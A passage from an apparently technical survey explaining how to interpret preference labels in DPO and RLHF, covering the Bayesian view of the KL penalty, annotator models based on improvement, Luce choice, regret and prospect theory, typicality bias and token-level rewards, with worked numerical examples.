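Subtracting 1.39 from each reward in the three-response example makes them all non-positive without changing any choice. The event O then has probability 0.25 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C. If we draw responses from the reference policy and keep each one with that probability, we keep 0.125 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 47.5% of all draws. The kept responses are 26% A, 32% B and 42% C, which matches DPO's policy for β = 1. Korbak and colleagues point out that filtering a model's outputs and training it with a KL penalty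 can therefore be two ways of approximating the same posterior.

A smaller β means stronger evidence and a larger update. With β = 0.5, the likelihood of each response is squared, as if the response had to pass two independent tests instead of one, and the kept responses have shares of 0.10, 0.24 and 0.65.

With β = 1, the constant log Z from the derivation of DPO is also the log probability of the event O, and the KL objective equals log Z minus the KL divergence from the policy to the posterior. In the example, log p(O) = log 0.475 = −0.74. The objective is −0.90 for the reference policy, which is 0.16 lower, and training raises it to −0.74. Statisticians call this way of approximating a posterior variational inference.

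Korbak and colleagues wanted to explain why the KL term is there. Without it, reinforcement learning makes models repetitive and less fluent. They argue that the model would collapse onto high-reward responses without the term even if the reward were perfect and the training algorithm had explored every text. They also point to Generative Distributional Control, which trains a model towards a target distribution without maximising a reward and gets results comparable to training with a KL penalty. They conclude that the standard method succeeds because of its target distribution rather than because it maximises reward. Their argument is about training and takes the reward as given, so it is compatible with all three readings of the annotator. For a Luce annotator, for example, the likelihood is p*(y)^(1/β) up to a constant.

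The trainer sets the prior's influence through β, and extra labels do not reduce it. They make the estimate of the likelihood more precise but do not make the likelihood itself stronger. With β = 1, the policy in the example gives C a probability of 0.42 whether the scores come from ten thousand labels or ten million. The Bayesian vocabulary can mislead here because in most Bayesian statistics the prior matters less as data accumulate.

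Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. It also does not explain why, empirically, average reward in RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which uses the Bayesian account to reason about what fine-tuned models do, cautions that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. A model whose training was stopped early need not be close to the posterior.

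### What depends on the reading

With β = 1, the policy in the example produces C 42% of the time. In the improvement reading, that is the rate the annotator wants. In the Luce reading, the annotator wants C 57% of the time, and the reference policy lowers the rate to 42%. In the reward reading, C is always the best response, and the policy produces other responses 58% of the time because it is kept close to the reference policy.

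The right way to set β also depends on which account of the annotator one adopts. If scores are rewards, β reflects how much the trainer trusts the reward and values the reference policy's variety, and no fact about the annotator makes one value correct. If annotators judge improvement, β describes how sensitive they are to it, and a wrong value gives a wrong estimate of p*. For a Luce annotator, β determines how close the trained policy stays to the reference policy, and there may be no value at which the trained policy equals p*.

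*Beyond RLHF* (2025) presents this as a problem for the reward reading. It starts from a target language model π* that developers want to learn, and assumes that annotators pick responses in proportion to π*(y)^γ, with γ > 0. This is the Luce reading with adjustable sensitivity. In machine learning, a penalty that keeps a model near its starting point normally compensates for scarce data, so it should shrink as data accumulate. But under the RLHF objective, a fixed β keeps the policy tied to the reference policy however many labels there are, while shrinking β to zero collapses the policy onto the highest-reward responses, so neither choice leads to π*. In a toy experiment with random distributions and the best β for each sample size, the error of RLHF levelled off above zero, while that of a corrected objective kept falling.

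The dilemma holds only if a target distribution exists. Someone who holds the reward reading can reply that closeness to the reference policy is part of the goal, so a policy has not failed by staying close to it. The target also depends on the assumed γ. For the choices in the example, γ = 1 gives (0.14, 0.29, 0.57) and γ = 0.5 gives (0.05, 0.19, 0.76), and both fit the labels perfectly.

The same paper proposes a loss that removes the reference policy from the score and adds a separate KL penalty. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred the output of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with this loss to human-written summaries 59.0% of the time, against 55.6% for DPO. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 49.1% and 47.3%, a difference not much larger than the variation between training runs. In a chat experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct won 53.2% of length-corrected comparisons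 on AlpacaEval 2.0 when trained with the new loss and 44.7% when trained with DPO, but the two versions scored almost the same on MT-Bench. These results make the loss a serious alternative to DPO, but they are weak evidence about annotators. The new loss computes its KL penalty on fresh samples from the model, which DPO does not do, and this difference alone could account for the gains. A more direct test would change the reference policy and collect new labels, because the annotator's choices depend on that policy only in the improvement reading.

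## Do annotators judge improvement over the reference model?

Two responses can give the same advice in different words, and one wording may be far more common than the other. Suppose an ideal assistant would use the common wording in one answer out of 100 and the rare one in one answer out of 10,000, and that the reference policy uses each at the same rate as the ideal assistant. An annotator who followed Luce's rule with this ideal distribution would pick the common wording 99% of the time, even though the advice is the same. An annotator who judged improvement over the reference policy would pick each wording half the time, because each is as probable under the reference policy as under the ideal distribution.

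In the improvement reading, DPO recovers the annotator's ideal distribution p* exactly. The strongest argument for this reading is that the log probability of a text depends heavily on things few people would call merits, such as how common its words are and how many other ways there are to make the same point. These affect log probability by about the same amount under different competent language models, so they cancel when we divide p* by π_ref, leaving what Dumoulin and colleagues call relative improvement. The usual way of collecting data also supports the argument, because if both responses come from the reference policy, both will normally be fluent, and the annotator has to choose on other grounds.

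### Differential information

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, whose theorem about log-ratios came up earlier, use Bayes's rule to make the idea of improvement precise. Let X be a property that a text can have, such as being safe or mathematically correct. They assume that the chance of having the property depends only on the text and not on the model that wrote it, and that conditioning the reference policy on X gives the target policy π*:

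P(X | y, π_ref) = P(X | y) and π*(y) = P(y | π_ref, X).

The differential information distribution, q, is the distribution of texts with property X if all texts were equally probable beforehand. By Bayes's rule, P(X | y) is proportional to π*(y)/π_ref(y), so

q(y) = [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] / Σ [π*(y′)/π_ref(y′)].

In the three-response example with β = 1, the reference policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the target is (0.26, 0.32, 0.42). The ratios of target to reference are 0.53, 1.05 and 2.11, which normalise to q = (0.14, 0.29, 0.57). Here q describes only the change from the reference policy to the target, whereas the Luce reading treats it as the annotator's ideal distribution.

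Such a property always exists. Won and colleagues construct it by setting P(X | y) to a small constant times π*(y)/π_ref(y), much as Korbak and colleagues construct the event O in their Bayesian account. This works for any target, so the property's existence is not evidence about annotators. However, the assumption that preference labels follow q could be false.

### Labels that record which model wrote the text

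Won and colleagues identify a way to build a dataset that makes this assumption true. The chosen responses come from the reference policy and the rejected ones from another policy, π_l. The labels record only which policy wrote each response, and nobody compares the texts.

Given a pair containing A and C, either the reference policy wrote A and the other policy wrote C, or the reverse. The probability that A has the "chosen" label is therefore

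π_ref(A) π_l(C) / [π_ref(A) π_l(C) + π_ref(C) π_l(A)] = σ(log [π_ref(A)/π_l(A)] − log [π_ref(C)/π_l(C)]).

This is the Bradley-Terry rule with log [π_ref(y)/π_l(y)] as the score. It agrees with DPO's formula if

π_ref(y)/π_l(y) ∝ [π*(y)/π_ref(y)]^β.

Going from the rejected policy to the reference policy must change the probabilities in the same direction as going from the reference policy to the target. Solving for the rejected policy gives π_l(y) ∝ π_ref(y) [π_ref(y)/π*(y)]^β, which is (0.71, 0.21, 0.07) in the example. The reference policy then writes C and the rejected policy writes A with probability 0.2 × 0.714 = 0.143. The reverse happens with probability 0.5 × 0.071 = 0.036. So 80% of the labels on pairs of A and C favour C, as the improvement formula predicts.

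Won and colleagues call this π_l the ideal source of rejected responses, and acknowledge that a trainer can't compute it without knowing the target. Solving the same condition for the target instead gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) [π_ref(y)/π_l(y)]^(1/β).

Any rejected policy that gives every text some probability therefore meets the condition for some target. DPO extrapolates the difference between the rejected policy and the preferred one, going further when β is small. The trainer may not want the resulting policy.

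The data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 come close to this design, since a large Qwen model wrote the chosen responses and a small one wrote the rejected responses. If the reference policy is neither of them, the same algebra gives a solution proportional to π_ref · (π_large / π_small)^(1/β), where π_large and π_small are the two Qwen models' probabilities. Won and colleagues note that developers commonly fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses, which brings it closer to the large model.

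They also try to show that the condition is natural. The log-margin of a policy is the log probability it gives to the chosen response minus the log probability it gives to the rejected one. Their theorem equates the condition with an ordering of the three policies by log-margin, and they find this ordering implicit in several other training methods. One direction of the proof is weak because it relies on choice probabilities close to 1. Score differences of 10 and 20 both give probabilities above 0.9999, so nearly equal probabilities in this range do not show that the underlying ratios are related by a power.

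### Why only the log-ratio recovers the target

Suppose the labels follow q raised to the power β, so that their underlying score is β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)]. A trainer wants to define a reward r_π(y) for each response y under policy π so that the loss is lowest exactly when π = π*.

By the lemma on scores, the loss is lowest exactly when r_π differs from the score behind the labels by a constant. Putting the target into the trainer's formula must therefore give β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + C. The trainer does not know the target, so the formula has to work for every policy that might be the target. That leaves only

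r_π(y) = β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] + C.

Conversely, if r_π has this form and matches the labels, then π/π_ref is proportional to π*/π_ref. Since π and π* both sum to one, they are equal.

The requirement that one formula work for all targets is essential. For a single known target, a trainer could add a correction to log π(y) that gives the right answer, but computing it would require knowing p* in advance.

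### Experiments with differential information

Won and colleagues first confirmed the theory's algebra on artificial data built to satisfy the condition. They drew a random reference distribution over a finite set of classes, made a target by flattening or sharpening it, and calculated the matching rejected distribution. A policy trained with log π as its reward converged to q, while one trained with log (π/π_ref) converged to the target and ended closer to it than policies trained with SLiC, ORPO, SimPO or Cal-DPO.

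In their experiments on real data, Won and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on two instruction-following datasets, UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro. They compared the usual reward, β log (π/π_ref), with β log π at β = 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02. A separate 27-billion-parameter reward model gave higher scores to the models trained with the usual reward. They conclude that these datasets are better understood as encoding the change from π_ref to the target than as encoding the target itself.

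The comparison does not show which reading of the annotator is correct. With unlimited data, both rewards would reproduce the same choice probabilities. The first leads to the policy π_ref(y) exp(Ω(y)/β) and the second to exp(Ω(y)/β), each normalised. Better results from the first show that multiplying by the reference policy helps, which someone who holds the reward reading would also expect. A few tens of thousands of labels are not enough to train a model to write, so a loss that ignores the reference policy discards most of what the model has learned about fluent text.

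The entropy measurements are more informative. Entropy is the average of −log p(y) over a distribution and measures, in nats, how widely the distribution spreads its probability. The distribution estimated from the UltraFeedback labels alone had an entropy between 464 and 696 nats, depending on β, while the reference policy had about 374. For Magpie-Pro, the range was 694 to 882, compared with 418 for the reference policy. If the labels directly described an ideal distribution of text, annotators would want text far less predictable than the reference model's. A correction to the reference policy does not have to make sense as a distribution of text, so the measurements fit better if the labels describe a correction. But a reward is also a correction in this sense, and the entropies come from trained networks, whose longer outputs could raise them.

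Won and colleagues use these entropies to explain why DPO often lowers the log probability of the chosen responses, as it did on both datasets. They argue that a high-entropy correction moves probability away from the peaks of the reference policy, where the chosen responses tend to lie. They also built a variant, DPO-PG, that raises the probability of chosen responses. After training on a third dataset, Magpie-G27, DPO-PG won 24.0% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, while standard DPO won between 25.4% and 30.0%. The difference was less clear with Magpie-Pro, where DPO-PG won 19.6% and standard DPO won between 18.5% and 23.4%. DPO-PG did better on eight question-answering benchmarks. They describe the link between entropy and these changes as a qualitative argument.

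### A target model with no reference in the score

*Beyond RLHF* also starts from a target language model π*, but its annotators pick responses in proportion to π*(y)^γ. This means f = γ and g = 0, so the reference policy does not affect their choices. There are two parts to the defence of this assumption. First, the Bradley-Terry form is conventional, and although it rules out cyclic preferences, more general models could replace it. Second, linking the annotator's distribution to the target makes it possible to prove that training finds the target. Earlier theoretical work proved that training converges to the solution of the RLHF objective, but did not explain why that solution is the right goal. The link's role in the proof is a good reason to state the assumption openly, but it does not make the assumption true of people.

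The link does yield a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model π̂ that maximises the likelihood of n labels satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π̂) ≤ constant × (C/γ²) × ln(|Π|/δ)/n,

averaged over prompts. Here |Π| is the number of candidate models, and C measures how well the responses in the data cover those that matter under the target. Ten times as many labels reduce the bound to a tenth, while halving γ quadruples it. The theorem requires the target to be one of the candidates and the scores to be bounded, and the constant can grow exponentially with that bound.

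The analysis sets the KL penalty to zero, which makes its objective the same as the β log π loss that did worse in Won and colleagues' experiment, with γ in place of β. The results are compatible because the theorem describes how the error shrinks as labels accumulate and has little bearing on a large model with limited data. With the KL penalty restored, the model that outperformed DPO on Reddit summaries also stayed closer to the reference policy. Its KL divergence was 24, against 54 for DPO, at 6.9 billion parameters, and 31 against 64 at 2.8 billion.

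Two more methods derived from the same assumption use a separate reward model. Preference distillation trains the policy to match the reward model's choice probabilities. It won 83.9% of comparisons with human-written summaries, against 82.5% for REBEL, an existing method with a squared loss. Adding an entropy bonus to RLHF raised its win rate from 82.0% to 84.0%. The standard deviations between runs were 0.6 to 1.0 points, so these gains are modest. Together with the Mistral results, they suggest that training needs to include the reference policy somewhere, but that a model can do just as well when the reference is not part of the annotator's score.

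### Changing the reference policy

The following test is inferred from DPO's formula, and none of these papers carries it out. If β stays at 1 and the annotator's ideal stays at p* = (0.26, 0.32, 0.42), but the reference policy changes from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the ratios p*/π_ref become 1.32, 1.05 and 0.84. The predicted chance of choosing A over C rises from 0.20 to 0.61, although neither text has changed.

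| Annotator | A over C, old reference | A over C, new reference | DPO policy, new reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges improvement towards a fixed p* | 0.20 | 0.61 | (0.26, 0.32, 0.42) |
| Judges only the two texts | 0.20 | 0.20 | (0.07, 0.21, 0.71) |

Annotators normally see a prompt and two responses, but not the reference policy's probabilities, so it is hard to see how a developer's choice of reference model could reverse their preference between A and C. They might discount text they find ordinary, but they would judge that from their own reading. DPO would recover p* only if their sense of the ordinary matched the reference policy. People who read hundreds of outputs from one model might learn its habits and tire of them, which would push their choices in the predicted direction. An experiment could test this by showing each of two groups many outputs from a different model, then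 asking both groups to judge the same pairs.

The difficulty is greater when two developers train different models on the same public dataset. The labels are the same for both, but the formula implies that the annotators' ideal distribution is (0.26, 0.32, 0.42) with the first developer's reference policy and (0.07, 0.21, 0.71) with the second's. The annotators cannot have had both ideals, so at most one developer can be right to interpret the labels as judgments of improvement over the reference model.

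A defender of the reading could let the target p* change with the reference policy. In Won and colleagues' definition, an annotator could judge only whether a text has property X, without knowing anything about the reference policy. The target would then be the reference policy conditioned on X. This is a plausible account of people, but it makes p* the result of applying the annotator's judgements to whichever model the trainer picked, rather than an ideal the annotator had beforehand. The account is therefore very close to the reward reading.

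The way the dataset is built can produce the 0.61 even if no annotator judges improvement over the reference model. If the new reference policy writes the chosen responses, and the trainer recalculates the rejected policy as (0.15, 0.28, 0.58), the labels favour A over C 61% of the time. If the rejected policy instead stays at (0.71, 0.21, 0.07), they favour A only 4% of the time, because the new reference policy writes C more often and its texts are always labelled "chosen".

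### Do annotators prefer typical text?

Discounting fluency would seem to require that annotators give typical text no extra credit. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that they do give it credit. Psychologists have long observed that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge easily processed statements as truer, so Zhang and colleagues modelled the reward as

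r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x),

where r_true is the real usefulness of the response, ε is noise that depends only on the prompt, and α is the weight on typicality.

They estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and used the difference in average log probability per token to predict which response was rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Each one-standard-deviation increase in the log probability difference multiplied a response's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness lowered the estimates of α to 0.46 and 0.49.

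Equally correct responses can still differ in quality. A clearer response may be both more helpful and more probable, and the regression would attribute the effect of its clarity to typicality. Also, neither of the two base models is the reference policy of a particular DPO run, so they serve as proxies for text in general.

Zhang and colleagues extended the check to four other datasets and five smaller base models, with 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The preferred response had the higher likelihood in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. They did not control for correctness in this check, and GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

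No direct replication of the HelpSteer estimate on new human labels seems to have appeared by October 2026. The nearest evidence concerns model judges. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined whether these judges favour text from their own model family, and found that they also favour text to which they assign higher probability, with a regression coefficient of 0.144. Controlling for this probability reduced the estimated preference for their own family by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Because the probability is the judge's own, the result applies directly to π_ref only where the judge and the reference policy are the same or similar models.

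### From typicality to repetitive output

A preference for typical text would make a trained model less varied. Putting Zhang and colleagues' reward into the solution of the KL objective gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp([r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)]/β).

Since exp((α/β) log π_ref(y)) equals π_ref(y)^(α/β), this becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β).

The noise term drops out because it is the same for every response to a prompt. If three responses are equally good and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then α = 0.57 and β = 1 change these to 0.59, 0.27 and 0.14. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and the first response gets 97% of the probability. Zhang and colleagues propose this as a cause of mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same joke or story every time.

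However, the estimate comes from a regression that used the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With β = 0.1, the exponent is then 1.057 and the three probabilities become 0.51, 0.30 and 0.19, almost the same as under the reference policy. The data support the direction of the effect much better than its size. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that collapse is not inevitable, since some models are more varied than the text they should match.

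### A positive weight and a negative g

Zhang and colleagues found a positive weight on log π_ref, whereas DPO's g function, −β log π_ref, gives it a negative one. The two signs are compatible because the regression compares responses of equal measured quality, while the improvement formula compares responses with equal probability under p*, which may itself favour typical text.

Suppose the annotator's ideal is p*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β). The improvement score is then

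β log p*(y) − β log π_ref(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + constant,

which is Zhang and colleagues' reward. Take two equally good responses with reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and let β = 1 and α = 0.57. The ideal probabilities are 0.654 and 0.346, and the ratios to the reference policy are 1.09 and 0.865. The annotator picks the more typical response 56% of the time, so typicality appears to help. Yet if the reference probability of that response rose while its probability under p* stayed the same, the annotator would pick it less often.

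The finding does count against the simple case of the two wordings, in which the ideal assistant and the reference policy use common phrases equally often. In that case, the improvement reading predicts a weight of zero for equally good responses. To fit a positive weight, the annotator's ideal assistant has to use common phrases more often than the reference policy does. That is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that annotators discount fluency.

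## Can the score stand for regret or perceived gain instead of reward?

Annotators may judge how good a decision was rather than how much reward it has brought so far. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe and speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car starts out close to crashing and escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher reward because only the scrape has been penalised so far, but Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the second.

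Suppose a scrape reduces the reward by 1 and a crash reduces it by 5. The first driver could have lost nothing but now faces a certain crash, so the driving in that clip caused an avoidable loss of 5. The second driver was bound to lose at least 1 and lost exactly 1, so the driving caused no avoidable loss. A clip's regret is this avoidable loss, which is 5 for the first clip and 0 for the second.

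### Regret and advantage

In reinforcement learning, an agent in a state s takes an action a, receives some reward and moves to another state. V*(s) is the highest total reward it can expect from state s onwards. Q*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards. The advantage of an action is the difference:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. The regret of a segment, a short stretch of behaviour, is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. If every action has a certain outcome, the values of the states in between cancel, leaving

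regret = V*(start) − [reward during the segment + V*(end)].

For the first car this is 0 − (0 − 5) = 5, and for the second it is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. Knox and colleagues propose that people choose between segments A and B according to

p(A ≻ B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A)),

so the score Ω is the negative of regret. The usual alternative takes the partial return, the sum of rewards within the segment, as the score. In the car example, the partial-return rule predicts that people pick the first clip 73% of the time, while the regret rule predicts less than 1%.

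Regret doesn't depend on luck, so buying a lottery ticket, usually a bad decision, has the same regret whether or not the ticket wins. An annotator who judges by results might instead use the change in expected return, which is the reward during the segment plus V*(end) minus V*(start). This measures how much better or worse off the agent is after the segment than it could have expected to be at the start. When nothing happens by chance, it equals the negative of regret.

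Labels based on regret can also distinguish between reward functions that labels based on partial return can't. Suppose an agent receives a reward of -1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step would make it better to wander forever than to finish. The partial returns of two segments of equal length would rise by the same amount, so only choices based on regret would change, because different actions would now be optimal.

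### A test with human annotators

Knox and colleagues recruited people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the routes of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, and coins and roadblocks changed this by $1. Participants learned the rules by driving the van, then each judged 40 to 50 pairs of route segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

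The regret rule predicted these choices with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret rule gave the option people chose a typical probability (a geometric mean) of 0.57, while partial return gave it 0.54. Regret predicted better, but neither rule predicted individual choices well.

A second analysis compared only pairs with the same difference in partial return. Participants still tended to prefer the segment that left the van in a better position relative to where it started, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. They therefore considered something that partial return leaves out.

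Knox and colleagues added a second batch of pairs solely to help the partial-return rule, so the comparison was not tilted towards regret. Without that batch, the partial-return rule had led to policies worse than random driving. With the combined data, both rules led to near-optimal driving when the training set was large, but regret did so more often when it was small. However, participants knew the exact reward for every event, which annotators reading chatbot replies do not. Nothing in the grid happened by chance, so the results also support the change in expected return as much as they support regret.

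### From regret to a loss

Fitting the regret rule directly is awkward because V* and Q* depend on the unknown reward and require solving the whole task. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL), found a way around this. They assume that optimal behaviour maximises reward plus a bonus for varied choices, −α log π(a | s) at each step, where α is positive. The optimal policy then picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/α). With the bonus included, V*(s) is exactly the amount that makes the probabilities sum to one, so

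π*(a | s) = exp([Q*(s, a) − V*(s)]/α) = exp(A*(s, a)/α).

Taking logarithms gives A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s). The unknown advantage is now a log probability, which can go straight into the regret rule. Leaving out the discounting of later steps, this gives

p(A ≻ B) = σ(α Σ_A log π*(a | s) − α Σ_B log π*(a | s)),

where each sum runs over the actions in one segment. As in DPO, putting the policy in training in place of π* gives the loss. Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited labels from an annotator who follows the regret rule, CPL recovers the optimal policy.

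This score has f = α and g = 0, the same as for a Luce annotator with adjustable sensitivity. But here the distribution represents the best way to act given some reward, rather than the Luce annotator's ideal distribution of text.

DPO's loss can be derived the same way, with a KL penalty of strength β towards the reference policy in place of the bonus. The same steps then give A*(s, a) = β log [π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)]. If a whole response y is treated as a single, final action, its advantage is r(x, y) − V*(x). V*(x) cancels between two responses to the same prompt, just as β log Z(x) does in the original derivation, which leaves DPO's loss.

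When segments contain several actions, the same formula gives a multi-step version of DPO. Hejna and colleagues suggest this version could suit annotators who see only a fixed set of behaviours and don't imagine alternatives far beyond it. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on this version of CPL.

Most of the experiments on CPL used a simulated robot arm and labels computed from regret, so they test the algorithm, not whether people's preferences follow regret. Hejna and colleagues also trained simulated walking robots on 100 or 500 human preferences, with mixed results. CPL scored 109.1 on one dataset, against 88.6 for a method that first learns a reward, but on another it scored 48.3 against 71.6. They suspect the second dataset doesn't fit the regret rule because its only annotator followed a plan fixed in advance. If so, the right model of how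 annotators form preferences can differ between datasets.

### DPO token by token

A language model chooses one token at a time, so a response is also a sequence of actions. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, take the state to be the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action to be the next token. If s′ is the text after adding token a, the optimal policy under the KL penalty satisfies

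β log [π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s).

The right-hand side is the token's advantage, so the implicit reward of a complete response is the sum of its tokens' advantages. In that sum, the intermediate values cancel and the value of the finished text is zero, which leaves the total reward minus V*(x).

The table shows a response with two parts, an opening and an ending. The reference policy picks each of the two openings with probability 0.5 and then each of the two endings with probability 0.5, and β = 1.

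| Response | exp(reward) | π*/π_ref, opening | π*/π_ref, ending | π*/π_ref, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening 1, good ending | 6 | 4/3 | 3/2 | 2 |
| Opening 1, poor ending | 2 | 4/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Opening 2, either ending | 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

In the last two rows, a promising opening with a poor ending gets the same reward as a weak opening with an ordinary ending. Labels on complete responses are enough to produce all these numbers, even though no annotator judged an opening on its own.

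The advantages of individual tokens therefore describe the optimal policy rather than anything annotators noticed. Many ways of dividing a reward among tokens lead to the same choices between complete responses, because an amount added at one token and subtracted at a later one cancels in the total. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) explicitly states the underlying assumption that the reward of a response is a combination of rewards for its tokens.

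The token scores can still be useful. Rafailov and colleagues introduced two errors into a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The erroneous tokens stood out in the scores of a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, although its training labels applied only to whole summaries. This is a qualitative result from a few examples. In a larger test with 256 posts, searching for more probable summaries by keeping five candidates at each step improved the win rate by 10–15%, but keeping more candidates made the summaries much longer and worse.

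### When reward and regret give the same choices

Reward and regret predict the same choices if both segments start in the same state, nothing happens by chance, and both end where no more reward can follow. Two complete responses to one prompt meet these conditions if the task ends with the response. In that case, ordinary DPO labels can't show whether an annotator was judging reward or regret, no matter how many are collected.

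The accounts differ for unfinished responses. Suppose annotators see only the openings in the table and all the reward comes at the end. If they judged by reward so far, they would pick each opening half the time. If they judged by the regret in DPO's formula, they would pick opening 1 at odds of 4/3 to 2/3, or 67% of the time. Under Knox and colleagues' original definition of regret, which compares each opening with the best possible continuation and has no KL penalty, they would pick it 75% of the time.

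The 67% depends on how the reference policy would finish the response. If it gave opening 1 its good ending only 10% of the time, the predicted choice probability would fall to 55%. For unfinished text, the regret reading of DPO therefore has the same problem as the improvement reading, because annotators would have to know how a model they cannot see tends to finish it. Complete responses avoid this problem because the reference policy affects only V*(x), which cancels.

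A chat can also continue after the reply that annotators judge, so a clarifying question may give the user no immediate help but make the next answer much better. An annotator who considers only the immediate reward would rate the question lower, while one who considers advantage might prefer it.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a trainer assumes people judge reward when they actually judge regret, the fitted "reward" is an estimate of the optimal advantage. If the estimate is exact, the mistake does not harm the final policy. The highest advantage in every state is zero, so no sequence of actions can total more than zero, and an agent reaches that total by taking the best action each time. The optimal policies are therefore the same as for the true reward.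 Reinforcement learning is then unnecessary, because the agent could just pick the action with the highest advantage in each state.

Errors in the estimate can matter more. Suppose it gives the best action in each of two neighbouring states an advantage of 0.1 instead of zero, and each of these actions leads to the other state. An agent that treats the estimate as a reward could go back and forth forever, collecting 0.1 per step. Knox and colleagues find that the damage depends on such loops. A text can't return to an earlier state because each token makes it longer, but a small positive error on every token would reward longer texts.

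CPL and DPO avoid this error because they learn probabilities, which must sum to one in every state. Hejna and colleagues prove that the advantage implied by any CPL policy is therefore the optimal advantage for some reward, though not necessarily the annotator's.

Knox and colleagues also use this result to reinterpret the training of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers fit a reward to single replies and ignore later turns, which is hard to justify if the reward measures only immediate benefit. If annotators judge advantage, they already take later turns into account, so choosing the best reply at each turn is correct.

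### Teaching annotators the assumed rule

A trainer can try to make people follow the preference rule that the loss assumes, instead of looking for the rule they already follow. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the delivery game and leaving the rewards that participants learned unchanged.

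First, they showed 39 people each segment's partial return and 43 people its regret, while a control group of 42 saw neither. They did not tell anyone to use the numbers. Both groups that saw a number made choices that fitted the rule based on that number better than the control group's choices did (p < 0.01).

Second, they taught people to calculate either regret or partial return and choose by it, with ten participants in each group. This again shifted choices towards the rule people had learned (p < 0.01). Training in regret also led to better learned rewards, but training in partial return led to comparatively poor ones, so labels that fit the loss better do not always produce a better policy.

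The training transferred only partly to a new game with a spaceship and different rewards. People trained in partial return kept following it (p < 0.01), but those trained in regret were no closer to the regret rule than the control group. The regret-trained group also reported more trouble concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning regret and then a new game was too tiring.

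Third, they changed only the wording of the question. This brought choices closer to the intended rule, but the effect was significant only for some rules in some settings.

These p-values show that the shifts are unlikely to be chance, but not how large they are. Still, the experiments show that the instructions and the screen partly determine how people turn the same rewards into choices. An annotation guide for a chatbot could have a similar effect, so a rule that fits one dataset may not fit another from the same annotators.

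Displaying the true regret is impractical outside an experiment because it requires knowing the reward. The improvement reading of DPO instead needs the probability of each response under the reference policy, which the trainer knows. An interface could display this probability and ask annotators to discount text that the model already produces often. None of these experiments tried this. If it worked, DPO's formula would describe the labels better, but the better fit would come from the instruction rather than from how people naturally judge.

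### Perceived gain and prospect theory

In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's psychological account of how people make decisions, people value outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and a loss weighs more than an equal gain. The score Ω can represent these values. Suppose three equally common responses bring gains of 1, 0 and −1 relative to what an annotator expected, and the annotator counts losses double. The scores are then 1, 0 and −2. With β = 1, DPO gives the third response a probability of 3.5%, compared with 9% if the annotator had counted gains and losses equally.

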